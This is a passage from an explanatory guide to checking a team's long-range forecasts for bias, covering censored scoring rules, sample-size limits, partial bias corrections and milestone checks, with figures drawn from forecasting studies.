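The planned horizons here are 1, 3, 5 and 10 years. The team should sort forecasts by these and not by realised horizon, which can make unbiased forecasts look biased. The exact day from which a horizon is counted also matters. Prieto had to count from the day staff submitted a grant for approval, which was later than the day they made the forecast, so his horizons were too short.

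Comparing forecasts with a baseline shows whether a good score reflects skill or an easy question. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The team should write down its baseline in advance, since it is easy to pick one afterwards that makes the forecasts look good.

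Recording each question's subject guards against mistaking a difference between subjects for an effect of horizon. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias and no clear effect of horizon. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. If a team with the same biases asked about benchmarks one year ahead and papers five years ahead, it would seem to become more optimistic at longer horizons, even if horizon had no effect.

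Someone other than the forecaster should grade each prediction, because ambiguous cases are common. At Open Philanthropy, the person who wrote a prediction usually scored it too, and Prieto warns that this may have biased the scores in the forecaster's favour.

### Asking the same question at several lead times

A team that asks each question only once can easily confuse difficulty with horizon. It can separate them in two ways. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running test of AI forecasters, asks for eight forecasts of the same data series on the same day, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead. This holds the forecaster's knowledge fixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, holds the event fixed by posing each of 322 prediction-market questions at five different dates.

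A yearly routine provides both comparisons. If the team answers the fusion question every March for 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead, it will have forecast the situation in March 2037 four times, in 2027, 2032, 2034 and 2036. It should fix this schedule in advance. *AIA Forecaster* spaced its five dates between a question's opening and its actual end, but a team working in real time doesn't know when a question will end.

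As with niplav's Metaculus snapshots, repeated forecasts don't add much to the sample size. The 322 questions produced 1,610 forecasts but only 322 outcomes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that forecasts of one ForecastBench series for different dates can also be dependent, even when an analysis counts them as separate questions.

### Scoring questions that are still open

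The fusion question can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a team that scores questions as they resolve will see too many yeses. Lehmann (2025) measured this bias on Metaculus in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. Only 35 of the 2,018 resolved questions had deadlines after the date he collected the data, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion would be much larger for a team whose questions mostly have deadlines ten years away.

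The simplest remedy is to score each check date when it arrives, even if the answer has been obvious for years. Having several check dates per question lets the team score some forecasts sooner. Lehmann gives the example of the 30-year earthquake probabilities for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. They can't be properly graded until 2038, but if the survey had given a probability for each year, anyone could grade the forecast up to the present.

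Fixed check dates also remove an incentive for forecasters who prefer early rewards to forecast too high. If credit comes as soon as an event happens, a high forecast can be rewarded next month, while a low one can be rewarded only at the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, looked for this effect among 202 active Metaculus forecasters. For events with a true chance of 30%, the average forecast was 32.9% if the event had a fixed date and 36.4% if it could happen early. They can't rule out that people simply misjudge events that could happen early. But on a small set of questions that could resolve early only as "no", forecasts were too low, which fits the incentive explanation. They expect the effect to grow with the horizon, though most of the forecasts they studied were for less than a year ahead. They prefer fixed check dates to the three other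 remedies they consider, but admit that a colleague who correctly predicts an early success will still get informal credit before the check date.

Forecasts of a date need a different method, because many of the events won't have happened by the time of the review. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, starts from the fact that an open question still carries information, namely that the event hasn't happened yet. Let $F(s)$ be the forecast probability that the event happens within $s$ years, $t$ the time when it happens and $c$ the time of the review. The team can score the forecast only up to the review:

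$$S_c = \int_0^c \left(F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\}\right)^2 ds$$

This is the continuous ranked probability score, cut off at $c$. If the team checks once a year, it becomes a sum of Brier scores, one for each year's question "Has it happened yet?" Here are two forecasters, reviewed after three years:

| | By year 1 | By year 2 | By year 3 | Score if it happens in year 2 | Score if still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
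| Cautious | 10% | 25% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Bold | 30% | 55% | 75% | 0.36 | 0.96 |

Suppose they give these forecasts for ten events, and four happen in year 2 while six are still open. Over all ten events, the cautious forecaster has the lower (better) average score, 0.51 against 0.72. If the team scored only the four events that happened, the bold forecaster would do much better.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows the same reversal in a simulation of 10,000 product failures. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When only those products were scored, a forecaster who always expected failures too soon beat one who had the same information and used it correctly. Scores cut off at 6 or 12 months ranked the correct forecaster first. Two other forecasters swapped places at around 6.5 months,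 so the person who forecasts short waits best may not be the best choice for long ones.

The cut-off score also works for medians, other percentiles and ranges whose ends are percentiles. It doesn't work for an average date, which depends on what happens long after the review, so the team should record medians. But if the event hasn't happened by 2030, a review that year can't show whether a median of 2035 or 2040 was more accurate.

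At any review, forecasts made in different years will have been open for different lengths of time. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives versions of the common scores for records like this. These scores reward honest forecasts as long as, after accounting for known differences between cases, when observation stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. A team breaks this condition if it stops tracking technologies that look hopeless.

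The team can also check its date forecasts for bias by adding up the probability each one gave to the event happening by the review. If 40 forecasts each gave 30%, the team should see about 12 events. If it sees seven, its dates may be too early, but the shortfall is only suggestive because chance alone would give a standard deviation of 2.9 events.

### What a small record can show

If events happen with probability $p$ and the team has $n$ independent forecasts, the standard error of the observed frequency is

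$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For events with a probability near 30%, a team needs 84 resolved forecasts to get a standard error of 5 percentage points. A true bias of 10 points is then two standard errors, so the team would get a statistically significant result only about half the time. Detecting that bias four times out of five would take about 165 forecasts.

Few teams will have 84 long-range forecasts. Only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions looked four or more years ahead. With the same share, a team making 100 forecasts a year would need six and a half years to make that many, and at least four more years for the last of them to come due.

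Shared shocks make this worse. If the outcomes of any two forecasts have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of forecasts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of just 0.05 between forecasts, 84 of them are worth about 16 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 5 points to 11. However many such forecasts a team makes, they are never worth more than 20 independent ones. Spreading forecasts over different years and subjects is better than adding similar ones. Dillon, in his Rethink Priorities analysis of PredictionBook, gives the pandemic as an example of a shock that would have affected many predictions made in 2015 on quite different topics.

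Even a tiny sample can reveal very large errors. Open Philanthropy made only eight of its scored predictions with more than 90% confidence, and slightly more than half of those events happened. If five of the eight happened, the 90% interval on the organisation's dashboards would run from about 35% to 83%. That interval is entirely below 90%, which is good evidence of overconfidence, but it is too wide to show whether a forecaster's next "95%" should be 80% or 50%.

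### Correcting part of the way

Suppose a team's forecasts are 2 points too high on average, but its 20 resolved long-range forecasts are 15 points too high. The standard error on those 20 is about 10 points, so subtracting the full 15 would mean trusting a very noisy number. Ignoring it would waste the only long-range evidence the team has. A compromise is to move part of the way from the overall bias $\bar{b}$ to the long-range bias $b_L$:

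$$\text{correction} = \bar{b} + \frac{n}{n+k}\left(b_L - \bar{b}\right)$$

With $n = 20$ and $k = 60$, the long-range record gets a weight of $20/(20+60)$, or 25%, and the correction is about 5 points. The team chooses the value 60 based on how cautious it wants to be, not from the data. For events with a probability near 30%, choosing $k$ means assuming that the true bias at a given horizon typically differs from the overall bias by $\sqrt{0.21/k}$.

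| $k$ | Assumed typical difference | Weight on the 20 forecasts | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points | 50% | 8.5 points |
| 60 | 6 points | 25% | 5.3 points |
| 200 | 3 points | 9% | 3.2 points |

I'd start near 60, since most records with comparable questions show only modest changes in bias between horizons. If the same shocks affect the 20 forecasts, their effective number should replace $n$. With a correlation of 0.05, they count as about 10 independent forecasts, and the correction falls to roughly 4 points.

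Subtracting points from a low forecast can give an impossible probability. For example, Dillon's line for horizons beyond five years turns 10% into −2%. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor avoids this. The factor that turns 30% into 25% is 7/9, and it also turns 10% into 8% and 2% into 1.6%. The team should keep the original forecasts and apply the correction separately. Otherwise forecasters who know about the bias may lower their own numbers, and the team will correct for it twice.

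### Widening ranges

The team can adjust its ranges the same way. Suppose its 80% ranges contain the outcome in only 12 of 20 long-range forecasts. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges would need to be about 1.5 times as wide to contain 80% of outcomes. With the same 25% weight, the team would widen them by about 13% for now, and by more if the next batch also falls short. Once it has enough errors at one horizon, it can build empirical prediction intervals from them, as researchers have done for energy forecasts.

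The team should count misses above and below the range separately, because only one end may be wrong. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports such a case in language models that forecast fast-growing quantities, such as measles cases early in an epidemic. At long horizons, the more capable models set the top of their ranges too high because they extended growth that later stopped. The bottom changed little. Widening both ends would have made these forecasts worse.

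### Milestones and short-range skill

A milestone can give an early check on a long-range forecast. Suppose the team gives a 40% chance that a fusion reactor will produce more electricity than it uses by 2030. It thinks that grid sales by 2037 have a 60% chance if this happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Its forecast for 2037 should then be

$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

In 2030 the forecast should move to about 60% or 10%, depending on whether the milestone is met, apart from the effect of other news. Writing these numbers down in advance stops the team from deciding afterwards that the milestone never mattered. But the result in 2030 tests only the 40% estimate for the milestone. The 60% and 10% can't be tested until 2037, and most of the team's long-range judgement went into them.

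As another kind of early check, ForecastBench (Karger et al.) scores each forecast on a prediction-market question by its distance from the latest crowd forecast until the question resolves. This helps spot outliers, but it can't reveal a bias that the forecaster shares with the crowd.

The other shortcut is to trust whoever forecasts best at short range. Skill does persist at similar horizons. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one tournament season and their accuracy in the next. It is less clear whether skill carries over to much longer horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on risks by 2100. This shows that good short-range forecasters disagree about the long-range risks, but it can't show whether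 they judge those risks better than others do.

Merrill and colleagues found that, in a simulated strategy game, the correlation between a language model's general capability and its accuracy was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. Measles forecasts showed a similar reversal between 2 and 16 weeks. In artificial data with steady linear growth, more capable models remained more accurate even when the series crashed, so this reversal seems to require accelerating growth that later breaks. The study tested language models rather than people, and general capability isn't the same as short-range forecasting skill. Still, a forecaster who is good at spotting trends could plausibly make the same mistake of expecting accelerating growth to continue.

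The scoring rule also affected the result. The more capable models did better on the strategy game's yes-or-no questions, even at the longest horizon, because scoring against a single threshold doesn't penalise a forecast for how far its upper range overshoots. A team that forecasts quantities should therefore score the whole distribution.

A team can compare its members' one-year and five-year scores, but with ten members even a correlation of 0.6 wouldn't be statistically significant. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to give good short-range forecasters somewhat more weight in long-range forecasts and to keep the others in the average.
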